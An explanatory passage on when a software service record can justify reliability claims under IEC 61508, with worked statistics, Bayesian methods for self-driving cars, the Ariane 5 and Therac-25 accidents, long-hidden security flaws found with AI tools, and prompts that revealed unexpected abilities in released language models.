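A 2010 query about how to apply Annex D led Ladkin and Littlewood to conclude that its information is sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had told Ladkin about developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL. In Ladkin and Littlewood's example, a client wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. At the lenient end of SIL 3, 30 million hours are enough at 95% confidence. They argue that the client still can't claim SIL 3, because the figures hold only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. For an operating system, everything that arrives between start-up and shut-down counts as a single input, and a sequence that long is very unlikely to occur twice.

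The demand profile must be stationary, meaning that inputs arrive with the same relative frequencies throughout the old use and the new. The burner controller from the previous section receives a stop command during ignition 100 times as often in its new plants. If its only fault is in handling that command, its failure rate could also be 100 times as high, so a record that supported a bound of one failure in 100,000 hours would support only one in 1,000.

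Engineers may not know everything that the software depends on. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developer had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that the software did not use them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with good GPS reception would not have revealed the problem.

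Runs must also be independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. Some protection systems in nuclear power plants meet this condition because they return to a fixed initial state after every demand. An operating system may not meet it, since traces of one run can influence the next. For example, the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed random numbers.

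The calculation can still be used with some software that has a memory. A program that reacts to a fast rise in temperature has to store earlier readings. Ladkin and Littlewood divide such a program into one part that works out how fast the temperature is rising and another that acts on the result. The second part has no memory, so the calculation can apply to it.

The product must stay unchanged, or the engineer would be combining the failure rates of different programs. Finally, somebody must detect every failure. If each failure has only a 50% chance of reaching the manufacturer, reports arrive at half the true failure rate, and the manufacturer needs twice as many hours without a report. It could correct for this if it knew the percentage, but it seldom does.

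The book chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's work concludes that the conditions make Annex D "all but inapplicable" to most software. It also rejects relaxing them slightly and accepting slightly less confidence. Software contains many points where a tiny difference in the input leads to completely different behaviour, so a small change in the demand profile may have a large effect. However, an engineer has a reasonable chance of meeting the conditions for a simple protection function that resets after each use.

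### The limits of testing and operation

Even if all the conditions hold, the number of hours needed can be too large to achieve. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years, and they could rarely afford more than ten because each copy is so expensive.

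Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by repairing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as the programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

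Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agreed on. Suppose three versions run once per second and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 90 million hours. If not, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs each, and they failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

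Testing also cannot establish that a particular set of versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

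Butler and Finelli's result applies to systems that process inputs quickly, such as flight controls with ten or more inputs per second. If a system received one input a month and testers could check each one in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. But most slow systems also take longer to process each input, and testers have to establish whether every output is correct.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Instead of asking for a bound on the failure rate, they asked how likely the software is to survive for a further period. Suppose an engineer begins with no preference for any failure rate over another. After t hours without failure, each possible rate λ has a weight proportional to e^(−λt), the probability that it would have produced the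 clean record. Averaging over all the rates with these weights gives the probability of surviving another s hours:

P = t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half, so 1,000 failure-free hours give only even odds of another 1,000 unless the engineer has other evidence. For the ten-hour flight to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, t must be about 10 billion hours, which is also Butler and Finelli's mean time to failure.

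In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the lowest failure rate engineers can validate depends on the system and the available evidence. They reject the common reading that the 1993 article set fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. For example, faster computers let engineers simulate far more demands than in 1993, but engineers then have to worry about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs makes mistakes.

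The requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed one failure in 10 million demands. For a reactor proposed in Britain in 2011, the limit was one in a billion. Demonstrating the stricter limit at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free demands, compared with 30 million for Sizewell B's.

A suitable design can reduce how much engineers have to prove from a service record. In the arrangement that Littlewood and Rushby studied, a complex main channel does the normal work, and a very simple second channel brings the system to a safe state if the first fails dangerously. Engineers can test the main channel and estimate how often it fails. The second channel may be simple enough for them to argue, from mathematical proofs and reviews, that it probably contains no faults.

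In the book chapter's example, the main channel fails in one of 1,000 demands and the second channel has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a fault. Multiplying these gives one in a million, and adding one in 100,000 for events that disable both channels brings the total to about 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers would need more than 270,000 failure-free demands to demonstrate that figure for a single channel by operation alone, at 95% confidence. They need about 3,000 to demonstrate the main channel's target of one in 1,000.

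### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Engineers usually know something about a product before it enters service, and Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the service record. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the observations to get a posterior distribution. A Bayesian assessor who is 95% confident in a claim assigns it a 95% probability, whereas 95% confidence in the classical calculation describes how reliable the method is.

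The difficulty is justifying the prior distribution. An assessor may have good grounds for being 90% sure that a product meets its design goal, but hardly any for choosing one particular distribution of possible failure rates. When the record contains few or no failures, that choice can determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this choice. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever prior distribution consistent with them gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fatal accidents no more often than human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Its engineers aimed for a rate 100 times lower, and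 the assessor is 90% sure they achieved it.

For a record without fatalities, the worst case consistent with this belief has only two possibilities. Either the cars meet the design goal exactly, with a probability of 90%, or they are just barely worse than human drivers. Each clean mile slightly favours the first possibility. The required number of miles is:

n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε)

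Here c is the confidence the company wants, θ is the assessor's prior confidence, p is the rate the company wants to claim, and ε is the design goal. The company needs 69 million miles if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%. The classical calculation, which an earlier RAND Corporation study used, requires 275 million (3.0 divided by the human rate).

Strong evidence from design and testing can therefore replace three quarters of the driving, but the conservative method is stricter than the classical one when that evidence is weak. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the cars are better than the design goal, because the assessor stated no prior belief about rates below that goal.

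A single fatality greatly increases the mileage an assessor would require. Suppose the company wants to claim a rate of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles. An assessor with 90% prior confidence would require about 190 million miles if there were no fatalities, but 3.9 billion after one. The classical requirement rises only from about 730 million to 1.15 billion. The assessor's requirement rises more because the fatality changes the worst case. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one fatality in a million billion miles, because of events such as a burst tyre. If the good cars were that safe, a fatality would be extremely unlikely, so observing one is strong evidence that the cars are bad.

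Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior distribution that is the worst case for one claim may not be the worst case for another, and that assessors who reuse it will err on the optimistic side. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the worst case for Littlewood and Strigini's question about survival. If an assessor was 50% sure beforehand that the software has practically no faults, their formula gives software that has run for t hours without failure at least an 83% chance of running for another t. With 90% prior confidence, the chance is at least 97%. With no prior confidence, the worst case is zero. Even Littlewood and Strigini's 50% chance of surviving another t hours depends on treating all failure rates alike at the start.

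### Changed contexts, correlated runs and imperfect records

The conservative method can also estimate how much more driving is needed when one of the conditions doesn't quite hold. Zhao and colleagues considered a company that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough for its claim there, and moves the same cars to a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the company needs no further driving. With 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million miles, and with 80% it needs 170 million. The same figures apply if the company stays in the first city and releases a new version of the software.

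The last figure is higher than the 69 million the company needed in the first city. That calculation began with 90% confidence in the design goal, whereas for the second city the assessor has only the comparison with the first.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the assessor holds both kinds of belief. A self-driving car operates in winter and then in summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. The assessor is also 80% sure, for each season, that the car meets its design goal. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 failure-free summer ones.

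With 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor has 84% confidence in the claim if there is no old winter record and 90% if there is one of 1,000 clean scenarios. Further winter driving adds little, because it can't settle whether the two seasons are comparable.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, used a model in which a failure can make the next run more likely to fail. They found that an assessor needs a minimum level of confidence before testing begins. Below this level, a growing number of successful runs eventually reduces confidence in the software.

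In an extreme case, software might fail in 1% of runs overall, but in streaks so long that it hardly ever switches between working and failing. It has nearly a 99% chance of starting in a working streak, and may then complete ten million runs without a failure. Good software that fails independently in one of a million runs would almost certainly fail at least once in ten million. The bad software is therefore more likely to produce a perfect record of that length. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a record with a few failures gives more confidence than a perfect one, because a failure followed by a success is evidence against long streaks.

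In some cases, assuming independence gives a conservative result even when the assumption is doubtful. But Salako and Muhammad, reviewing this work in 2025, note that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that safety claims based on coarse logs can be dangerously optimistic even if the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. They considered a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In their illustration, a detailed log of 50,000 decisions shows two failures of each type, while a coarser log would show only that four failures occurred, without giving their types.

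A detailed log is difficult to produce. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, this doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, usually by simulation, and the result depends on their assumptions about the other road users.

### Is a software failure rate meaningful?

Some engineers reject this approach entirely. Daniels and Tudor argue that software has nothing like corrosion or fatigue, and that statistical methods for parts that wear out make unwarranted assumptions when applied to programs. They point out that DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, does not allow safety assessors to use software failure rates as they use hardware failure rates. They want evidence, before software enters service, that it is safe.

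One example is a program whose counter can hold numbers up to 65,535. The program works until the run after the counter reaches that number, when the counter returns to zero and the program fails. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day. In both cases, the probability of failure differs between runs.

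For a single copy of the leap-day program, the classical calculation gives a valid bound. At 95% confidence, 35,040 failure-free hours support a bound of about one failure in 11,700 hours, and the program's real rate of one failure every four years is well within that. But the bound does not show that the program is certain to fail the next day. If a million copies run for the same four years, they collect 35 billion hours, which would support a bound of less than one failure in 10 billion hours. The real rate is more than 300,000 times higher, and all the copies fail on the same day.

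The defenders of failure rates accept part of the objection. Butler and Finelli wrote in 1993 that software is either correct or incorrect, and that to this extent its reliability is "meaningless". But they held that a system containing software fails at random, for the reason Schäbe and Braband later gave. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions exclude both of Daniels and Tudor's programs, because the first retains information from earlier runs and the second depends on a date that is absent from the record. Daniels and Tudor list many of the same conditions, including an identical demand profile, an unchanged version and effective fault recording. The two sides differ mainly over how often real software meets these conditions.

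Daniels and Tudor also object that a single failure forces the engineer to start again. But the chi-squared formula allows for any number of failures, so the engineer has to start again only if the software is repaired.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that engineers can't do without probabilities. Critics who want better development methods in place of failure rates must still show that software made with those methods will cause few enough accidents, which is itself a claim about probability. This argument leaves open whether hours of operation are good evidence for a given program. To establish that they are, the engineer has to examine how the program stores information and what can trigger its faults.

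In the formula, a million copies running for one hour count as much as one copy running for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor object that a million one-hour runs give no confidence that the software will run for even two hours. The same objection applies to the fleet of a million cars. After three years it has accumulated 1.2 billion hours, but each car has run for only 1,200, so a fault that takes 2,000 hours of driving to appear would not be in the record.

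## When has a good service record misled engineers?

Several well-known accidents happened after the same software had apparently worked for years. They show which conditions of a proven-in-use argument can fail, but not how often a good service record misleads engineers, because nobody holds an inquiry into reused software that keeps working. The Ariane 5 rocket and Therac-25 radiation machine accidents happened before the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared, so the engineers weren't breaking its rules. In both cases, a proven-in-use claim would have failed under those rules if they were properly applied.

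### Ariane 5 and the flight path of Ariane 4

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up and exploded on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), this system was practically the same as that of the previous model, Ariane 4, particularly in its software.

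One part of this software aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, and the board presumed that the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

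The alignment function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 flew much faster horizontally than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The unit's processor then shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same program and had failed for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond cycle. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

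The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload and partly because they reasoned that these values had physical limits or a large safety margin. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

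Nobody tested the inertial reference unit with Ariane 5's trajectory, although a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of complete flights, but dropped the idea in 1992. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

The old and new uses were therefore not similar enough. Schäbe and Braband point out that the change of environment would have invalidated any argument based on operating experience. The service record was also short. They count 116 Ariane 4 missions of about an hour each, including flights up to 2003, so the record in 1996 was even shorter. At 95% confidence, 116 hours without a failure are only enough to conclude that the failure rate is below one in 39 hours. The alignment function had run for only about 40 seconds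 of each flight, or 77 minutes across all 116 flights.

The board also criticised the project's view that software is correct until somebody shows that it is faulty, and recommended the opposite assumption. It wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, much like the safety manual that IEC 61508 requires for existing software. Such a statement would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

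### The Therac-25 radiation machine

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada had one, and that the machines had been in use since 1983, apparently without incident. Then, between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some died.

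AECL reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, in the Therac-25. The earlier machines had independent hardware to prevent dangerous settings, whereas the Therac-25 relied largely on software. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. A manager later told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but under questioning explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the average failure rate was no higher than one in 900 hours.

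The cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before its first accident, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. The program could miss a correction made during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. One part of the program then prepared the machine for electrons while another kept the settings for X-rays, which need a far stronger beam. The patient, who died five months later, was supposed to receive 180 rads, but simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000.

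The machine and its software were the same as before, but the operator had become faster with practice, which changed the demand profile without anyone deciding to. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and couldn't reproduce the error, so the centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

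This time, the operator remembered what she had typed, which gave the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, a great advantage over AECL's earlier testers. He worked with her to repeat exactly what she had done. According to Leveson and Turner, the two discovered after much effort that typing speed mattered, and Hager then practised until he could produce the error at will. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say that he couldn't reproduce it, Hager could explain how.

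The Therac-20 contained the same fault, but its hardware prevented the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, and then not at all for months. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Nobody connected the blown fuses with a programming error until a physicist there heard about the Therac-25. A record of overdoses on the Therac-20 would have been empty even though its software was failing repeatedly. Ladkin and Littlewood require engineers to record such masked failures as well.

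A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While an operator prepared a treatment, the program repeatedly ran a routine that added one to a counter. The program checked the position of a part in the beam's path only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. Leveson and Turner explain that the overdose occurred because the operator pressed the "set" button just as the counter returned to zero.

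### Why the Therac-25's record looked clean

The machine often recorded an overdose as an underdose because the intense beam overwhelmed its radiation detectors, which then gave a low reading. At Tyler, the display showed that 6 of 202 units had been delivered. In an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, it showed "no dose", so the operator tried again four times.

AECL also failed to collect and share reports. After the first accident, in June 1985, the hospital physicist in Marietta, Georgia, asked the company about a possible overdose, and the patient sued later that year, but AECL didn't investigate. In February 1986, it told the Yakima hospital that the machine could not have caused an earlier injury there, arguing in part that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage" (quoted in Leveson and Turner). But AECL had already changed the machines because of the Hamilton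 accident.

Regulators had little information of their own. Hospitals in the United States didn't have to report device failures to the manufacturer or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until Congress changed the law in 1990. A government study found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. At a 1% reporting rate, a proven-in-use claim would need 100 times as many operating hours without a reported failure as it would if every failure were reported.

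Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments by the day before the first accident. They count each treatment as one hour and compare the total with the 300,000 failure-free hours needed for SIL 1. A proven-in-use claim would therefore have fallen short by a factor of six, even if AECL had detected every failure and met all the other conditions.

If each treatment counts as a demand instead, 50,000 treatments without an overdose would show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most about one overdose in 16,700 treatments. The six known overdoses in roughly 100,000 treatments up to January 1987 give the same rate. So even a completely accurate record in 1985 would not have ruled out the overdose rate later observed.

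All six overdoses occurred in the second half of that period, at a rate of about one in 8,300 treatments. At that rate, the chance of no overdoses in the first 50,000 treatments would have been about 1 in 400. The estimated number of treatments may be wrong, earlier overdoses may have gone unrecorded, or the machines may have become more dangerous as operators got faster.

Ed Miller of the FDA wrote in 1987 that the Therac-25 radiation therapy machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without accident. He thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment, and concluded that designers must prevent catastrophic results when software fails. AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the cause. Leveson and Turner call it a "naive assumption" that reusing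 software makes a system safer because the software has already been used extensively.

### A single input missing from the record

A small difference between two uses can invalidate a proven-in-use claim. In an example from Ladkin and Littlewood, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. That combination does not appear in the service record but occurs occasionally in the new installation, where the demand profile is otherwise the same.

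Suppose the record contains 3 million demands without failure, enough to claim at most one failure per million demands at 95% confidence. In the new installation, one demand in 10,000 switches on the maintenance mode. The old and new profiles match for 99.99% of demands, but the software now fails at least 100 times as often as the supplier claimed.

If a fraction *d* of the demands changes, the probability of failure can rise by as much as *d*. To support a claim of one failure in a million demands, engineers would have to know that far fewer than one in a million had changed. This is why Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the demand profiles be identical, not just similar.

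Under IEC's 2016 specification for reused software, the proven-in-use claim would fail if the buyer documented every input combination and found one missing from the service record. Under the looser requirement that the two uses be "sufficiently close", an assessor could easily accept the claim, because the buyer may not know that the missing combination has a special meaning. Ladkin and Littlewood add that an insider who knows its meaning could almost continually stop the software from working.

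### A failure log that failed

In Ladkin's hypothetical example, a temperature sensor fails in a harsher plant because its log overflows and stops the program. Ladkin asks whether a failed log can correctly record its own failure and the consequences. If it can't, a supplier who relies on the log has no evidence about this kind of failure.

According to Ladkin, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 would have allowed the supplier to use the sensor in the new plant because an assessor could judge the conditions "sufficiently similar". The claim would have failed under the stricter 2016 specification.

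After the supplier in Ladkin's story corrects the fault, the software counts as a new version, so its operating hours start again from zero. The supplier checks the code thoroughly, sells another 100 sensors and collects half a million failure-free hours, enough for SIL 1. Then a customer asks for SIL 2, which requires 3 million hours. The supplier tells the customer to come back in two or three years, and the customer buys from a competitor that keeps far less detailed logs but has followed the development methods in the standard. An assessor approves the competitor's product, although Ladkin does not say which sensor is safer.

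### Security flaws that went unnoticed for years

Some security flaws have remained in widely used software for much longer than the faults in the Therac-25. Shellshock was a flaw in Bash, a program for giving commands to a computer. It dated from 1989 and became public in September 2014. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, was in released versions from March 2012 until it became public in April 2014.

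AI tools have recently found even older flaws. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware (the built-in software that starts a server). One of the company's internal research models helped find it. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years* that Google found the same flaw.

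Another AI system found four flaws, between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, in EPICS, control software for particle accelerators and other large scientific installations. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes a security director who says the search took three hours and 49 minutes. The director attributes the flaws to the engineers' priority, which was to keep a particle beam stable for decades. Facilities may leave the software unchanged for years because rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments. Long, stable operation is good evidence that the software can control a beam, but not that it can withstand an attack.

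Widely used programs can easily accumulate more operating hours than the safety standards require. A million computers running a program continuously for two years accumulate 17.5 billion hours, 58 times as many as the lenient end of SIL 4 requires at 95% confidence. Those hours can't support a claim about security if few attacks occurred during that time or nobody noticed the attacks. The Heartbleed bug, for example, could expose private data without leaving any sign in a server's ordinary logs.

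The standards' conditions for proven in use would not necessarily have caught these flaws. A program may fail as rarely in ordinary use as its record suggests and still contain a flaw that an attacker can exploit. IEC 61508 leaves most security questions to other standards.

### Random use and deliberate search

Suppose a program fails on only one of the roughly 18 billion billion possible 64-bit values. If a million computers each process 1,000 randomly chosen values per second, they will take 585 years on average to reach that value. A programmer who reads the code and notices that it handles this value differently can make the program fail on the first attempt.

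After ten years without a failure, the computers would have processed more than 300 million billion values. The usual calculation would give an extremely low upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound would be correct for random inputs. It couldn't be used to estimate how long the programmer needs to find a flaw, because the programmer doesn't choose inputs at random. People who search for a flaw can study the code, look for unusual cases and use the result of each attempt to choose the next one.

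In November 2026, a researcher used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in the programming language Java in about an hour, with less than $200 worth of AI use (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World*). This was a successful search, so it doesn't show how often the same methods find nothing. Still, an hour is very little time to find a serious flaw in software that about 90% of the largest American companies use.

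Earlier searches can also miss a flaw. The faulty code in EDK II dates from April 2008. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the time the flaw was found, maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and other projects had tested it automatically with large numbers of generated inputs. An unsuccessful search is better evidence than ordinary use that a program has no such flaw, but its value depends on the searchers' methods and effort. A security engineer quoted by The IT Nerd says to companies that report no serious flaws, "If you haven't seen them in your systems, you haven't looked." The engineer works for a security company and so has a commercial interest in persuading them to look.

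The demand profile can change quickly once somebody finds a flaw. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that an OpenAI model found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, in October 2026. Attempts to exploit it surged as details leaked online, Booth (2026) reported in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*. A fix doesn't protect every user immediately. Anthropic expects that the fix for EDK II could take months to reach the servers that need it.

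## What have new prompts revealed in released models?

A different prompt can be enough to reveal an unknown capability or flaw in a language model, whereas people who search for flaws in ordinary software usually study its code. Users and researchers have repeatedly raised released models' scores by rewording the request, in some cases from near failure to near mastery. The best-measured early cases date from 2020 to 2023 and concern models that developers have since replaced.

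### Working step by step

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, failed most multiplication problems in the company's own tests. In July of that year, within weeks of getting access, users found that GPT-3 could solve a problem if they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through it step by step, according to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*. Nobody had predicted this before the release, and several academic groups later rediscovered the technique.

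In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how much the technique helped. They put eight solved examples in front of each question. The examples in the ordinary prompt gave only the answers, while those in the new one also showed the working. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a later version of GPT-3 improved from 15.6% to 46.9%, and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs, improved from 19.7% to 63.1%. Google's PaLM, which outsiders couldn't use at the time, improved from 17.9% to 56.9%.

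A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then fed the reasoning back with a request for the final answer. They used the same version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had offered since early 2022. Its score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, compared with 33.8% when the prompt instead gave eight examples without worked reasoning. On GSM8K, its score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

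The researchers used text-davinci-002 over the internet, without handling its weights, but they ran the old and new prompts on the same named version. The ability to solve these problems was therefore available to every customer with access to that version, whether or not they knew how to prompt for it.

### Why the steps help

Wei and colleagues give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model answered 27 when asked for the answer at once. When the prompt included a worked example, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the right answer.

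A language model writes its reply in small pieces and does a limited amount of calculation for each. If the reply has to start with the answer, the model must do all the arithmetic before writing anything. According to Gwern, models such as GPT-3 have no separate memory for intermediate results, so they have to keep them in their own output. Once the model has written "3", it can read the number back, and only 3 + 6 remains. Most training text doesn't show its working in this way, which may be why GPT-3 didn't do so unless prompted to.

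Breaking up a problem also makes each part easier, which matters because an error in one step spoils all the later ones. A model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time solves the whole problem only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but raising its accuracy on each step to 99% raises that to 95%.

Wei and colleagues tested some simpler explanations on LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% with examples that included working. To test whether the model just needed more computation before it answered, they had it write a row of dots first, and it scored 6.4%. They also put the working after the answer, to check whether it helped only by giving the model better access to relevant knowledge, and the score was 6.1%. Writing only an equation gave 5.4%, apparently because it was hard for the model to turn the whole story into an equation in one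 step. The improvement therefore seems to depend on reasoning in words before answering.

The technique didn't help everywhere. It made most small models worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. GPT-3's score on single-step problems fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. Kojima and colleagues found no improvement on commonsense questions.

Developers soon built the technique into their models. According to Gwern, it was standard by 2023 to train models on text in which another model had written out its steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates the first models trained specially for reasoning to about 2024. These models write intermediate steps unprompted, so asking for them now adds little. A tester who forgot to ask in 2022 could have missed most of a model's ability at arithmetic, but the same oversight would matter much less today.

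### Chess in the right notation

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a given text instead of holding a conversation. Within days, a user named Grant Slatton reported that it played chess at a rating of about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player. *Debunking the Chessboard*, a study that his report inspired, notes that Slatton had earlier tried ChatGPT with GPT-4. He had concluded from the chat models that GPT couldn't play chess.

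The prompt that worked was the record of a chess game in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", which the model continued with the next move. In another user's test of 180 games, 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal. Carlini, a computer scientist and casual player, lost to the model and connected it to a chess website so that anyone could challenge it. Carlini thought it played like a human. In one game, for example, it reached a strong position but lost after attempting a mating attack that didn't work.

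This case is less clear-cut than the arithmetic ones because Slatton used both a new prompt and a model with different weights. It was a mistake to treat the chat models' poor results as a test of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a separate product with a similar name that nobody outside OpenAI could have tested before September.

Dynomight's *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (2024) compared 13 models against the chess program Stockfish on its lowest setting. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was far better than all the others. Dynomight considered four explanations:

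- Large models learn chess from their first round of training, but the later training that makes them follow instructions destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained this model on more chess games.
- Some network designs suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model learns chess well only if games make up enough of the total.

In a follow-up, experimenters tried different prompts and a little fine-tuning. Willison (2024) found the prompting results more convincing, and reports that giving the model three examples of a position with a valid next move produced a "huge boost in performance". Having the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing a new one also helped, perhaps because this let it reconstruct the position. These results suggest that the prompts caused at least some of the weak play.

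Training data probably matters too. Willison quotes an OpenAI paper saying that GPT-4's training data included chess games in standard notation, but only by players rated 1800 or higher. If OpenAI used similar data for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, that would explain why a bare list of moves works so well. It would also fit a forum discussion, *Could illegal moves be explicitly prohibited in the prompt*, in which users found that ChatGPT handled a board drawn with chess symbols badly. One user suggested that it had seen many lists of moves in training but few pictures of the board. A person who understands chess can switch between the two with little trouble, so a tester could easily pick the wrong one and not suspect that the choice mattered.

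### A general model in medical examinations

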